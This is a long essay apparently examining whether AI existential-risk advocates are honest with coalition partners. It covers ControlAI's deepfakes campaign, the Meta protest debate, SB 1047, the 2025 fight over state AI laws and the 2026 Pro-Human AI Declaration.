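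*The Spectre haunting the “AI Safety” Community* (Alfour, 2026) describes how ControlAI moved from short campaigns on several subjects to a sustained one on extinction. In a reply on LessWrong two years after the deepfakes campaign, Oliver Habryka, who runs the site, called that campaign misleading. He said it made deepfakes seem a much bigger problem than they are, relied on "extremely cherry-picked statistics" and tried to create a mood instead of making arguments. He also guessed that it was in bad faith. He suspected that ControlAI mainly wanted to slow AI down, and he thought that without the risk of extinction, such heavy regulation of deepfakes would plainly fail a cost-benefit test.

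Alfour denied all of this. He pointed out that the campaign's page did make arguments, namely that deepfakes help fraudsters and abusers and that anyone can make one from a single photograph or ten seconds of speech. The fuller case was in the policy report. He said most people find non-consensual sexual images abhorrent, and asked Habryka which passages overstated the problem. He also invited Habryka to set out his cost-benefit case, which Habryka did not do in that exchange.

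On the first test, Habryka is partly right. ControlAI wrote that sexual deepfakes had increased by over 400% in a year and deepfake fraud by 3,000%. It didn't say how many cases there were, so the second figure could mean a rise from 10 cases to 310 or from 10,000 to 310,000. The Future of Life Institute used the same two percentages. It also promoted a staff member's opinion piece headlined "Humanity is one convincing deepfake away from a global catastrophe", a large claim for a campaign about fake videos. Still, Habryka was wrong that the campaign made no arguments, and the lack of context for the figures doesn't show that ControlAI disbelieved its own warnings.

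The second test is harder for an outsider to apply. Habryka could point to the demand that safeguards be hard to get round. Read strictly, that demand would stop companies from releasing the weights of many models. Many existential-risk advocates oppose such releases for other reasons. But women's organisations with no known interest in extinction risk backed the same approach, so the overlap doesn't prove that the stated reasons were false.

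Alfour's essay is better evidence of ControlAI's motive. He writes that ControlAI ran its early campaigns "to get things going funding-wise", and that it turned to superintelligence once it had raised the money. If there were no extinction risk, ControlAI might well have supported a ban on deepfakes, but it probably would not have spent seven months campaigning for one.

The result on the third test depends on the reader. A member of Parliament who read only the statement would not have learned what worried ControlAI most. An organisation that looked up its partners could have found out quickly, since the Future of Life Institute had published the pause letter less than a year before, and Alfour says ControlAI was already talking about extinction as well. The open letter is a similar case. Insurance Journal (2024) reported that Andrew Critch had put it together and described him as an AI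 researcher at UC Berkeley. That is accurate, but a reader wouldn't learn from it that he had also co-written a research agenda on how AI might threaten humanity.

No partner appears to have complained publicly, which is mild evidence that the campaign passes the fourth test. Any grievance partners had might be about ControlAI's departure more than its motive. ControlAI left them with draft bills for Britain and the United States, but deepfakes remained a problem. When a commenter under Alfour's essay looked up five British politicians in early 2026, some of what he found concerned deepfakes and women whose images the chatbot Grok had "nudified". A partner who had known that deepfakes were a short-term project for ControlAI could have planned for it to leave.

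The charge of bad faith is therefore unproven. But the campaign left out something its partners had reason to want, and it could have added this to the statement in one sentence.

### Is silence about extinction dishonest?

Alfour's essay sets a stricter standard than most of ControlAI's critics do. The "Spectre" of its title is a tendency among existential-risk advocates to find respectable reasons not to share their fears with the public and politicians. Engineers can test models, policy specialists can join think tanks that rarely mention extinction to legislators, and donors can fund both. Alfour thinks each choice is defensible on its own, but that together they left the public uninformed for about ten years.

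In the comments, Alfour added that many people would consider it dishonest for someone who believes in extinction risk to work for an AI policy organisation without making that belief abundantly clear. He wrote that if staff at Britain's AI Security Institute care mainly about extinction, it is bad that the institute's report on AI trends doesn't mention it.

By that standard, a campaign statement about deepfakes that never mentions extinction also falls short. Alfour comes close to admitting this, since he lists the campaign among the things ControlAI did before it escaped the Spectre. He denies only that it misled people *about deepfakes*. These positions are compatible because a message can describe its subject accurately without disclosing its author's motives.

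The standard seems too strict for the institute, though. A civil servant who writes a government report speaks for the government, and readers want her measurements, not her reasons for taking the job. An advocate who asks another organisation to endorse a campaign should tell it more about his reasons, because it must decide whether to trust him.

### "Hiding under the banner" at the Meta protest

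A similar disagreement arose over a protest by existential-risk advocates against Meta in September 2023. On an effective altruism forum, one participant argued that polls already showed many voters could be persuaded to worry about AI killing everyone, so advocates should make that case directly. He saw nothing to gain from "hiding under the banner" of moderate harms from today's models. He also feared that if advocates did so, legislators would protect people from those harms but not from extinction.

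Another participant rejected the word "hiding". She thought existing harms were closely related to existential ones, because both come from failing to make systems do what people want. She also wanted interest groups with shared goals to build coalitions, having watched other movements break into factions. Her example was a law that would treat the most advanced models like nuclear power plants, which companies can't open without meeting a long list of safety criteria. If artists' groups helped pass the law in return for a criterion on intellectual property, she would call that a strategic partnership.

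Her proposal does well on the second test, since she called the artists' complaint totally legitimate. But she also valued a long list of criteria because it "literally just buys us some time". Artists might not mind helping to delay companies if they got their protection, but they would object to a criterion drafted so loosely that it caused delay without protecting anyone's work. The advocate should explain both reasons to them at the start and let them draft the criterion.

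She also argued, less convincingly, that the public isn't very sensitive to subtle differences in messaging, and that precision matters more when legislators draft a bill. The 2025 message test found large differences between themes, so the public does notice some differences. And if people can't tell a warning about copyright from a warning about extinction, advocates have more reason to be clear about which one they are giving.

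### Can a field mislead by accident?

The most sweeping accusation came from a LessWrong commenter, who said that people worried about extinction deliberately blur the line between present and existential harms because it wins them favour with the political left. He gave four examples:

- Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk argued that near-term and long-term harms were the same.
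- The course AI Safety Fundamentals listed about a dozen left-wing "AI issues" before it reached the subject of AI taking over.
- President Biden's executive order on AI was largely about discrimination and bias.
- Safety staff at OpenAI blurred protecting the company's brand with protecting humanity, which gave them more influence inside the company.

Another reader offered a more innocent explanation from his experience of AI research. A researcher who thinks controlling advanced AI may be important can't test a catastrophe directly, so she tests something similar on a small model and gives the long-term danger as her reason. Psychologists similarly test twenty undergraduates to learn about the mind. Other researchers understand this convention. But AI researchers also run important companies, so the convention reaches people who may take the name of a "long-term safety" team literally.

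The commenter admitted leaving out links for some of his examples because finding them was too much work, and none of his four examples shows intent. Covering two subjects in one law isn't equivocation. Cambridge researchers who accept the continuity argument can sincerely say that present harms may grow into existential ones, though calling the two identical would be an exaggeration. But the innocent explanation accounts better for research papers than for the order of topics in an introductory course, which it explains poorly.

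The word "safety" can mislead even when nobody intends it to. In a comparable case from the Stanford encyclopedia, Steffi tells Paul about a talk on "Lewis and the Christians", meaning the philosopher David Lewis. She has said nothing false, but Paul expects a talk about C. S. Lewis. Similarly, a donor who hears that a laboratory published fifty safety papers may imagine work on preventing a takeover, when almost all the papers are about removing faults from chatbots. Whether the ambiguity is innocent or calculated, advocates could remedy it by naming the harm, writing "tests for discrimination" and "tests for loss of control" instead of calling both "safety tests".

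### When an honest message looks like a trick

Whether a message misleads is a separate question from whether people think it does. An honest advocate may never gain a partner's trust, while one who is good at misleading with true statements may keep it for years. The encyclopedia retells a joke about two travellers on a train from Moscow. One says he is going to Pinsk. The other knows this is true but calls him a liar, because he must have said it to make people think he was going to Minsk.

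King's *How to respond to the recent condemnations of the rationalist community* shows how an honest message can run into this problem. King wanted to answer the TESCREAL critics kindly, so he wrote to Timnit Gebru and Emily Bender and published the letters. He told each that he was more familiar with existential safety but valued her work, named something of hers he had found insightful, and said he was saddened that people in his community had treated her harshly. He invited readers to send similar emails.

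One reader warned that someone already suspicious of the community could find the letter backhanded, overly familiar or condescending, whatever its author intended. The wording gives this some support. King ended his praise by saying that to say otherwise "would be irrational", which made the compliment partly a statement about his own rationality. He also told Gebru that her paper showed "the dangers of AI" through the electricity that can go to useful systems. She had objected when the pause letter used the same paper to support its own account of AI's dangers.

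King passes the first three tests. He seems to have meant what he wrote, he disclosed his main concern in the first sentence, and he advised members of his community to join AI ethics groups openly so that nobody would see it as infiltration. But he justified joining by comparing it to working at an AI company, where "making them more rational is a good thing". An AI ethics researcher who read this would learn that the newcomers hoped to improve her thinking, and she would probably object. The plan is honest because it is open, but King isn't offering to leave her priorities alone.

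Other readers thought the letters were pointless. One compared the critics to trolls and said it was best to ignore them. Someone later called one such early dismissal obviously wrong in hindsight, and said that more olive branches would have been better, if only to leave a public record that safety advocates had tried to "play nice". But a friendly letter written mainly for the record fails the first test, because the friendliness isn't sincere.

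The reader who warned King had a better suggestion, which was to build trust through joint action on subjects that both communities care about, such as surveillance, predictive policing and misinformation. He didn't think people who work on extinction needed to rank these subjects higher. Joint action can correct an unfair suspicion, but if the suspicion is fair, the advocate has to change the message.

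### What does concealment cost?

Legislators respond to the harm people describe to them. They could have made deepfakes a crime, as ControlAI proposed, and dropped the duties on developers, which were the only part of the proposal with much bearing on extinction. Victims would have gained something, and nobody could have complained that legislators had ignored the campaign.

*Isn't it smarter to avoid talking about extinction?* argues against campaigning on other AI harms instead. Nate Soares, who leads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), grants that the remedies for deepfakes, AI-assisted terrorism and superintelligence overlap a little. But he thinks governments are very unlikely to find an adequate response to superintelligence by accident while focused on something else. He has watched acquaintances warn about AI-assisted terrorism for years and sees no result that would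 prevent superintelligence. He also says there may not be time to lead people gradually from familiar worries to unfamiliar ones.

In *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, Soares describes advising acquaintances who were drafting SB 1047, a California AI bill that would, roughly, have required companies to file yearly safety reports. He advised them to be much more explicit about extinction, but he thought the resulting text barely hinted at it. The governor vetoed the bill in 2024, so we don't know what it would have achieved, or whether a blunter version would have reached the governor at all.

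Concealment also puts trust at risk. Soares says that an advocate who considers an issue secondary will tend to argue for it in ways that don't quite make sense, and that listeners will conclude he is either confused or hiding something. This point is stronger than his broader claim that people are good at spotting dishonesty, which is doubtful because Rogers and colleagues cite several studies in which people were bad at detecting lies face to face. Listeners could also learn of the concealment from the essays advocates write about their strategy on public websites.

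Whether concealing a concern about extinction gains an advocate more support depends heavily on the chance of discovery. Suppose 60 of 100 civil-rights groups would join an audit campaign that didn't mention extinction, and 45 would join one that did. If the groups discovered the omission, all but 10 would leave. Concealment brings in more groups on average only if the chance of discovery is below 30%, because 60 × 0.7 + 10 × 0.3 = 45. With a 10% chance, one secretive campaign looks worthwhile. After four such campaigns, however, the chance that somebody has found out is 34%, and the advocate would have done better to be open from the beginning.

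The calculation leaves out the harm to the partner. A women's organisation that had vouched for a campaign would have to explain to its members why it hadn't known what the campaign was for. The organisation's opponents could also dismiss its real complaint about deepfakes as a front for somebody else's cause.

### Should advocates mention extinction first?

MIRI and ControlAI now have a policy of telling everyone about the risk of extinction. MIRI (2024) wants the major powers to shut down the development of the most advanced AI worldwide, and gave three reasons for saying so bluntly. First, many organisations already take a pragmatic line, and some of their staff agree with MIRI in private but soften the message in public. Second, audiences are tired of political manipulation and recognise it. Third, only the full message would move governments to do something so drastic, because ordinary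 bargaining would reduce a strong law to a useless compromise. MIRI accepted that some people would stop inviting it.

ControlAI began its Direct Institutional Plan in March 2025. Its staff email lawmakers, brief them on superintelligence and extinction, and ask for public support. Alfour says experts had advised him to raise "current issues" instead, warning that politicians wouldn't listen. By February 2026 his group had briefed more than 150 British lawmakers, and 112 had signed a statement calling for binding regulation of the most powerful AI systems. The House of Lords held two debates in January, one on extinction risk and one on a possible moratorium on superintelligence. Alfour found persuasion the easiest step because most lawmakers hadn't heard of the danger.

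These results show that frankness can win some support, but they are weak evidence that it works better than the alternatives. A critic in the comments counted only 35 of the 650 members of the House of Commons among the signatories, and noted that 33 had signed a motion about chatbots and children that same month. Signing is also easy, because the statement says that scientists and chief executives have called extinction a global priority, and a lawmaker can affirm that without sharing their fear. Nobody in the discussion said how many lawmakers ControlAI had approached, so we can't work out a success rate.

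One signatory, Ben Lake, had given a speech on the dangers of superintelligence. ControlAI also lists him as a supporter of the earlier deepfakes campaign. Perhaps that campaign led him to support the later one, as defenders of indirect approaches would hope, but a politician with a general interest in AI might have supported both anyway.

*Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* makes the opposite recommendation. It notes that 80% of Americans told Gallup in October 2025 that they wanted rules for AI safety and data security even if development slowed down, yet governments had weakened or postponed such rules. The essay connects this failure to years of messages about catastrophe. Alex McCoy of Humans First gave Transformer a related reason to begin with people's immediate worries, saying that having them "doesn't mean that they don't believe in Skynet." On the other side, *The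 current bottleneck is political will, not research* complains that policymakers are "still worried about the wrong risks". That could mean advocates have talked too much about other harms, or that they have talked about extinction without convincing anyone.

Much of this argument is about which concern an advocate raises first, but honesty depends on whether he discloses his main aim. If he begins with discrimination and mentions extinction three sentences later, he addresses his listener's concerns and she still learns his main aim before she decides anything. Some broad coalitions go further and put both kinds of concern in one public text, such as the Pro-Human AI Declaration. MIRI's other objection remains, since an advocate who thinks only a worldwide halt would be enough may see little point in an audit law, even if he campaigns for it honestly.

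Opening with extinction has a drawback with AI ethics researchers, because many of them have heard the argument and rejected it. Alfour's claim that people only need informing doesn't apply to them. Leaving extinction out is worse, because they are also the people most likely to look up who is asking. An invitation to join an audit campaign could deal with both problems in a few lines: "We work mainly on the risk that advanced AI kills very large numbers of people. You may think that unlikely, and this bill doesn't depend on it. We support its tests for discrimination and will oppose any version that drops them, but we would probably not be campaigning for audits if we weren't worried about extinction." A partner can later check whether the organisation did oppose versions without the tests, so the advocate should include that promise only if his organisation has agreed to keep it.

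## What happened when broad coalitions were tried?

Researchers haven't tested whether AI ethics groups accept an invitation that openly mentions extinction. The next best evidence comes from campaigns in which people with different worries about AI acted together or failed to. Each outcome had several causes, so these cases show what can happen but not how often.

| Case | Organiser | Who joined | Demand | Was the organiser's main aim public? | Result |
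|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley summit, 2023 | British government | About 100 guests, few from civil society | Shared understanding of risks from the most advanced AI | Yes | More than 100 groups and individuals protested |
| California's SB 1047, 2024 | A state senator and three advocacy groups | Actors' union, women's groups, AI scientists | Safety duties for makers of the costliest models | Mostly | The legislature passed it and the governor vetoed it |
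| State AI laws, 2025 | Nobody in overall charge | State officials, parents, musicians, civil-rights and existential-risk groups | No federal ban on state AI laws | Yes, though aims differed | The Senate removed the ban, and the president later issued an order against state laws |
| Pro-Human AI Declaration, 2026 | Future of Life Institute | 313 organisations and 908 people | 33 principles | Yes in the institute's documents, less so in a partner's petition | Signatures, publicity and a new coalition |

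### Who got a seat at Bletchley Park?

The British government's AI Safety Summit concentrated on extreme risks from the most advanced AI. On 30 October 2023, two days before it opened, more than 100 organisations and individuals called it "a missed opportunity" in an open letter to Rishi Sunak. Three British groups coordinated the letter: the Trades Union Congress, the digital-rights organisation Open Rights Group, and Connected by Data, which campaigns for communities to have a say over AI (Cantwell-Corn, 2023, *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a “missed opportunity”*). The signatories included Amnesty International, the American union federation AFL-CIO, Mozilla and the AI Now Institute.

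The signatories objected that the meeting was closed and was about "remote" risks from systems whose makers wanted to shape the rules. They described harms that AI was already causing: an algorithm could get a worker fired, a lender could profile an applicant by postcode, and police could rely on discredited software to predict crime. They wanted the communities most exposed to these harms to have "a powerful say and equal seat at the table".

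They told Sunak that dealing with present harms would "lay the foundations for managing future risks". The AI ethics side was using a form of the continuity argument to support putting present harms first.

Sunak's representative for the summit, Matt Clifford, had said that only 100 people could attend because the venue was small, according to Verdict's *Workers most affected by AI will be marginalised by UK summit*. The venue's size does not explain how the government divided the places. The free-expression group ARTICLE 19, which had signed the letter, complained in *UK AI safety must start with protecting human rights at home* that very few places went to civil society.

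The letter came too late to change the guest list, but it was widely reported, including on the BBC's main evening news. The governments' declaration at the summit mentioned fairness, bias and privacy, but diplomats had probably settled most of its wording before the letter appeared, so the signatories can't take much credit for that.

Critics could also speak at the AI Fringe (2023), a series of events in London and elsewhere whose organisers wanted to include communities that earlier discussions had left out. Connected by Data helped edit the Fringe's report. But the events were separate from the summit, and their speakers had no part in what ministers agreed.

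The signatories objected that ministers had chosen the subject without the people AI was already affecting. The government had not misled them, because it had been open about its interest in extreme risks. It had also hardly involved them, so they could not complain of being used. Existential-risk advocates who draft their demands before looking for partners invite the same objection, however honest they are about their aims.

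### SB 1047 and the limits of a broad list of supporters

California state senator Scott Wiener, a Democrat, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. The bill covered AI models that cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to write a safety plan, keep the ability to shut a model down, hire outside auditors and protect whistleblowers. The state attorney general could have sued a careless developer over a catastrophe, such as one with mass casualties.

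Three advocacy groups sponsored the bill. One was the political arm of the Center for AI Safety, which had organised the extinction statement. The others were Encode Justice, a youth organisation, and the Californian branch of the Economic Security Project, which campaigns against poverty and corporate concentration. The bill also proposed a public computing cluster for researchers and small companies, which would do little to prevent extinction but might reduce the largest companies' control over AI. The bill resembled the package in the worked example, in which each partner gets something it values.

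The actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the National Organization for Women, and more than 100 Hollywood actors, directors and writers urged Governor Gavin Newsom to sign SB 1047. The two organisations had also joined the campaign against deepfakes, which is slight evidence that support can carry over from one cause to another. But both might have backed the bill without the earlier campaign.

The union evidently still put its members' voices and faces first while backing a bill about catastrophes. In the same month, Newsom signed two bills the union had supported on digital copies of performers, one covering living performers and the other covering dead ones.

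The broad list of supporters did not include some people whom the AI ethics community might be expected to follow. Mozilla, Hugging Face (where Margaret Mitchell worked) and the open-source research group EleutherAI jointly raised concerns about the bill's effect on open models. The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li said it would hurt universities and small developers. Wiener changed the bill so that developers would not have to shut down copies they no longer controlled, but critics still feared that a developer might be liable for what strangers did with a downloaded model. Better wording about shared values would not have settled this dispute over open weights.

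Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a California bill aimed at catastrophic risks, on 29 September 2024. He objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, regardless of whether a system made critical decisions or was used in a high-risk setting. AI ethics researchers often make the same criticism. He had also signed more than a dozen other AI bills that season, on subjects such as deepfakes and disclosure. The passage of several laws on present harms that year is hard to reconcile with the claim that extinction warnings use up legislators' political will.

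OpenAI, Google, Meta and several Democratic members of Congress, including Nancy Pelosi, also opposed the bill, so it would be wrong to blame the veto mainly on critics from the open-source community. The bill's passage through the legislature doesn't show how much the actors and women's groups helped, because Wiener's party had large majorities in both houses.

A year later Newsom signed SB 53, a milder bill from Wiener. It required large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, and it protected whistleblowers, but it left out the earlier bill's rules on liability for catastrophes. Encode and the Economic Security Project's Californian branch sponsored both bills, so they kept cooperating after the first one failed. But between the two bills, an expert group co-led by Li had advised Newsom to favour transparency, and this advice may have influenced him more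 than the coalition's membership did.

### The 2025 fight over state AI laws

In May 2025 the US House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. This is called pre-emption, because federal law displaces state law. The bill threatened very different groups. Civil-rights groups stood to lose state rules on biased decisions, parents would lose rules on chatbots, and musicians would lose protection for their voices. Existential-risk advocates would lose the chance of another bill like SB 1047. Many governors and state attorneys general, including Republicans, objected to losing their powers.

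These opponents had an easier task than people writing a law together. They only had to agree that the ban was bad, so nobody had to hide a motive or discuss licensing, open weights or which tests an auditor should run.

In late June, Senators Ted Cruz and Marsha Blackburn agreed on a compromise that would shorten the ban to five years and exempt some state laws on children's safety and on the use of people's voices and likenesses. The second exemption mattered in Blackburn's state, Tennessee, which has a large music industry. The compromise could have split the opposition if parents and musicians had accepted it. But critics warned that the exemptions were too weak to protect even the laws they named, and Blackburn withdrew her support within about a day. On 1 July the Senate voted 99–1 to remove the ban.

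The coalition survived an attempt to divide it, but perhaps only because the offer was poor. Without loopholes in the exemptions, parents' groups would have faced a harder choice. The coalition was also weaker than the margin suggests, since Cruz himself voted to remove the ban once it was certain to fail. State officials would have defended their powers without being asked by advocacy groups.

The two AI communities did not form one organisation after their shared victory. Later that July, more than 90 labour, civil-rights, environmental and consumer groups launched the People's AI Action Plan in response to the Trump administration's AI policy, according to ConsumerAffairs' *Consumer groups launch 'People's AI Action Plan' to counter free-for-all development*. The AI Now Institute's list of members includes DAIR, which Timnit Gebru founded, and Data & Society. The Future of Life Institute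 is not in its alphabetical place on the list. DAIR and Data & Society were evidently willing to join a very broad coalition, at least when its organisers shared their priorities.

President Trump returned to the subject in December 2025 with an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatening to withhold some federal broadband money from states whose laws his administration found too burdensome. In a statement the Lawyers' Committee (2025) published on 12 December, leading civil-rights organisations condemned the order as an attempt to stop states from protecting their residents. They had a particular reason to object because the order criticised Colorado's law against algorithmic discrimination.

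A president can't repeal a state law by himself, so pre-emption still required an act of Congress. Lawsuits could at most strike down particular state laws. States' freedom to pass AI safety laws was still debated enough in July 2026 that Engagious included it in its focus groups.

Congress could still divide the allies with a better offer than the one Blackburn rejected, such as strict federal tests for loss of control in exchange for overriding every state law on AI. Existential-risk advocates might be tempted, but civil-rights groups would lose rules like Colorado's and gain nothing they had asked for. Partners who had agreed only to oppose a ban would have no shared position on such an offer. Their 2025 votes and letters show which policy they supported, but not whether any of them had begun to rank AI harms differently.

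### How the Pro-Human AI Declaration was written

The Future of Life Institute, which had organised the pause letter, made the most ambitious attempt in 2026. Its text, *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), sorts 33 principles into five themes: human control of AI, the danger of concentrated power, human experiences such as childhood and family life, personal freedom, and companies' responsibility for their products. Some news reports, including TAG24's *Left, right, and faithful unite in coalition demanding human control over AI*, gave the number as 34, probably because a draft on a page the institute made for participants lists one principle twice.

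About 90 people met in a New Orleans hotel in January to ratify the text. The Verge's Tina Nguyen (2026) reported in *Inside the secret meeting that led to the AI political resistance* that guests didn't know who else was coming until they walked into the room. They included church leaders, conservative academics, union representatives and the people who had urged Bernie Sanders to run for president. Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the institute, had invited them. An earlier meeting in Manhattan had tested the idea.

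At least 94% of those present approved every principle. That is striking for such a mixed group, but the organisers had chosen the guests and worked on the draft in earlier workshops, so they could have removed the most divisive demands before the vote.

In 2017 the institute had published AI principles with the support of Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, who all run AI companies. This time it invited nobody from the industry. Emilia Javorsky, who directs its futures programme, told Tina Nguyen that she had seen corporate interests come to dominate other meetings through their size and money. Critics such as Timnit Gebru and Alex Hanna have long made a similar complaint about AI policy in general, so the decision removed one reason for the AI ethics community to stay away.

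The institute published the text on 4 March 2026 with the support of more than 40 organisations, according to NBC News' *Pro-human AI declaration brings together unlikely group calling for trustworthy tech*. The reporter disclosed that the organisation funding his fellowship had received money from the institute. The current version of *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) lists 313 organisations and 908 people, including Steve Bannon, the consumer advocate Ralph Nader, the American Federation of Teachers, the Congress of Christian Leaders and Yoshua Bengio.

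Signatories commit to very little. They agree with "the spirit" of the principles, and only the institute signed the preamble. One signatory, Mustafa Suleyman, co-founded DeepMind and in November 2025 announced a team at Microsoft to build what he called humanist superintelligence. The third principle would prohibit developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public strongly supports it. Suleyman may sincerely accept that condition, but people who want to shut down projects like his can accept the same text, so it leaves open the hardest question, which is whether those projects should continue.

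### Whose demands are in it?

The principles can be sorted roughly by who first pressed for them. Several have more than one origin, so another reader might put a few in different rows.

| Who pressed for it first | Principles | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Existential-risk community | 7 | No race to superintelligence, off-switches, no systems that copy themselves or resist shutdown |
| AI ethics community | 10 | Honest claims about what AI can do, no monopolies, rights over personal data, no undue company influence over rules |
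| Both | 4 | Labels on AI-made content, developer liability, independent standards, meaningful human control |
| Parents', faith, labour, consumer and conservative groups | 12 | Protection of children, defence of family bonds, widely shared prosperity, no legal personhood for AI |

By this count, the existential-risk community contributed fewer principles than the AI ethics community did. But the count doesn't measure how important each principle is. A ban on superintelligence would change the industry far more than a principle that AI should solve "real problems". The largest group of principles came from people who belong to neither community, which fits the organisers' hope of starting a popular movement.

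The 33 principles don't mention extinction. They also don't mention discrimination, race or policing, which are central subjects for AI ethics, or copyright and the treatment of the workers who label training data. They do cover privacy and monopoly, but someone denied a loan by a biased system would have to rely on general words such as "accountable".

The organisers may have left out discrimination to win conservative support. The institute's page for participants lists staff from the American Civil Liberties Union and the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), but also from the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. Republicans would probably have resisted a principle on racial bias, and the organisers wanted support from both parties. No account of the meeting confirms this explanation. If it is right, civil-rights groups gave up more for unity than parents or churches,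 whose concerns appear in full.

The page also lists a participant from Black in AI Safety and Ethics and one from Demand Progress, a left-leaning campaign group. Demand Progress' entry says that everyone worried about AI is on the same side and that the quarrel between AI ethics and AI safety is counterproductive for both. EPIC, Demand Progress, the campaign group Ekō and the Economic Security Project's Californian branch all had staff on the list for New Orleans, and each of them or a sister organisation had joined the People's AI Action Plan. A few organisations therefore connected the coalition that DAIR had joined with the one that the Future of Life Institute had joined. Existential-risk advocates might do better to approach these organisations first, rather than write to the people who criticised the pause letter.

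### Why did Meredith Whittaker sign?

The most surprising signature from AI ethics was Meredith Whittaker's, because she had called existential risk a ghost story. She is president of Signal, the private messaging app, and co-founded the AI Now Institute, where she is still chief adviser, according to AI Now Institute's *Meredith Whittaker*.

Whittaker had also made a more personal objection in May 2023, when the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton resigned from Google and warned that AI could destroy humanity. She told Fast Company that Hinton's publicity tour was disappointing because he had not supported Gebru and Mitchell when they took risks to challenge the companies that control AI. Hinton had said on CNN that Gebru's concerns were less "existentially serious" than his own. In a passage quoted by Hasnain, in *Researcher Meredith Whittaker says AI’s biggest risk isn’t ‘consciousness’*, Whittaker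 said she was stunned that anyone would say this about harms that fall hardest on Black people, women and disabled people.

The main accounts of the launch don't give her reasons for signing in 2026. *This is What it Means to be Pro-Human* (Hardin, 2026), the institute's announcement, names her but quotes only two other people, and Tina Nguyen's article doesn't quote her either. She may have come to take extinction more seriously, but she didn't need to, because the declaration includes much that she already wanted. The headline of her 2023 interview called the corporations that control AI its biggest risk, and the declaration opposes monopolies, liability shields and company influence over regulators. She also works for an organization whose whole business is privacy.

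Her signature therefore shows that a critic of extinction warnings will sometimes endorse a document organised by people who issue them, but not that her priorities changed. Under this strategy, existential-risk advocates should not cite it as proof that she now fears superintelligence.

Neither the institute nor the press has named anyone in AI ethics who declined an invitation. The guest list was meant to be private, so outsiders can't tell who declined and who was never invited. A critic might decline for reasons familiar from the earlier quarrel: the institute's wealthy donors, its part in the pause letter, and a text that leaves out discrimination. Some would also refuse to share a platform with Bannon, whatever they thought of the principles.

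### Did the partners keep their own priorities?

The clearest evidence is from the AFL-CIO Tech Institute, which published a separate statement alongside the declaration. The institute supported "the spirit" of the principles and all five themes, then added eight demands, including stronger labour rights, more collective bargaining, copyright protection, and a say for workers in how companies develop AI. It also warned of "discriminatory" outcomes, a word the declaration doesn't use, and refused to accept that AI adoption is inevitable. Bender and Gebru had made the same objection to the pause letter.

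This is a good model for a partner who worries about co-optation. The AFL-CIO Tech Institute could sign the shared declaration and still put its own ranking on the same web page, where any legislator who reads the declaration can find it. The organisers gave up very little by allowing this.

Randi Weingarten, president of the American Federation of Teachers, gave Tina Nguyen a similar account of her union. She missed the New Orleans meeting but helped draft the text, and said the union and the institute had been "on parallel tracks" without knowing it. The union already had guidelines for AI in schools. She thought it could put only limited pressure on lawmakers over child safety by itself, but that unions, churches and political opponents together would make them nervous. She joined to advance an aim she already had, as the strategy would lead us to expect.

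Other remarks are harder to interpret. Javorsky said she kept hearing participants say that they would not have "the luxury of debating all of those other issues" unless they got AI right. Anyone who believes that has put AI above taxes, schools or abortion, at least for now. These participants may have changed their priorities, but towards AI in general rather than from discrimination to extinction. Javorsky also works for the organiser, so she would be inclined to remember such remarks.

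Alan Minsky, who leads the Progressive Democrats of America, complained of psychological harm, unequal wealth and companies' contempt for basic protections. He then accused Altman and Musk of no longer being troubled by an existential threat to humanity. Nobody recorded how he ranked these concerns before the meeting, so we can't tell whether the institute had influenced him. Several of the famous signatories didn't need persuading, since Bannon, the broadcaster Glenn Beck, the businessman Richard Branson and the former national security adviser Susan Rice had already signed the institute's 2025 call for a ban on superintelligence.

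No partner complains of being used in the published accounts, but most of these accounts date from the week of the launch, when partners had the most reason to be pleased. The closest thing to a dispute concerned the AFL-CIO's name. Based on information from the institute, The Verge reported that the federation had signed, then published a correction because only the federation's Tech Institute had. The mistake was probably honest, but support from the country's largest union federation impresses readers much more than support from a small organisation within it, so organisers should check such names with special care.

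### Petitions and advertisements

The institute's main aim is easy to find in its own announcement, where it says it works to steer technology away from "extreme large-scale risks" and lists the ban on superintelligence as the third principle. A member of the public might see the declaration presented very differently, though. Ekō's petition page, *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), tells readers that AI spies on them, addicts their children, and raises their energy and healthcare bills, and that billionaires are using the world as a laboratory.

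Ekō's page mentions larger dangers, saying that AI should not "wipe us out" and asking for laws against "runaway AI". But it attributes the text to "AI experts, technologists, artists, parents, workers, faith leaders and scholars" and names the Future of Life Institute only beside a link near the bottom. Coalition partners normally recruit supporters in their own terms, but here the organisers can count someone who signed because of her electricity bill as a supporter when they ask legislators for a ban on superintelligence. One more sentence on the page, saying who convened the meeting and what the institute works on, would remove the doubt about whether signers know what they are supporting.

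In February 2026, before it published the declaration, the institute also launched Protect What's Human, an advertising campaign in Iowa, Kentucky, Maine, Michigan and North Carolina with a budget of up to $8 million. It said people in those states were already feeling AI's economic effects. All five states also elect a senator in November 2026. As a charity, the institute cannot endorse candidates, but it can try to make them expect questions about AI.

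To show that the principles were popular, the institute surveyed 1,004 likely voters on 19 and 20 February, asking them to choose between opposing statements (Future of Life Institute, *New Poll*, 2026). Eighty percent preferred to keep humans in charge, with strong oversight, while 10% preferred fast, lightly regulated AI. Sixty-nine percent wanted to prohibit superintelligence until somebody proves it safe. These majorities are large, but few people would choose the fast, lightly regulated option as the institute worded it. Respondents also did not have to make the choice that strains a coalition, which is deciding which principles to give up to get the others.

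None of this separates the effect of the declaration from the effect of the money spent around it. If voters in Iowa are more worried about AI by November, they may have seen the advertisements, read about the Hugging Face break-in or lost a job. The institute could have learned more by randomly choosing which of several similar states saw the advertisements first, then surveying all of them.

Five days after the launch, the institute announced that Florida's governor, Ron DeSantis, had told state agencies to work with it on harm from AI companion chatbots. They were to produce training for crisis counsellors and a form for reporting harm. Officials must have planned this before the declaration appeared, so the coalition didn't cause it. But it shows the institute working on a present harm that has little to do with extinction, which a sceptical partner might count in its favour.

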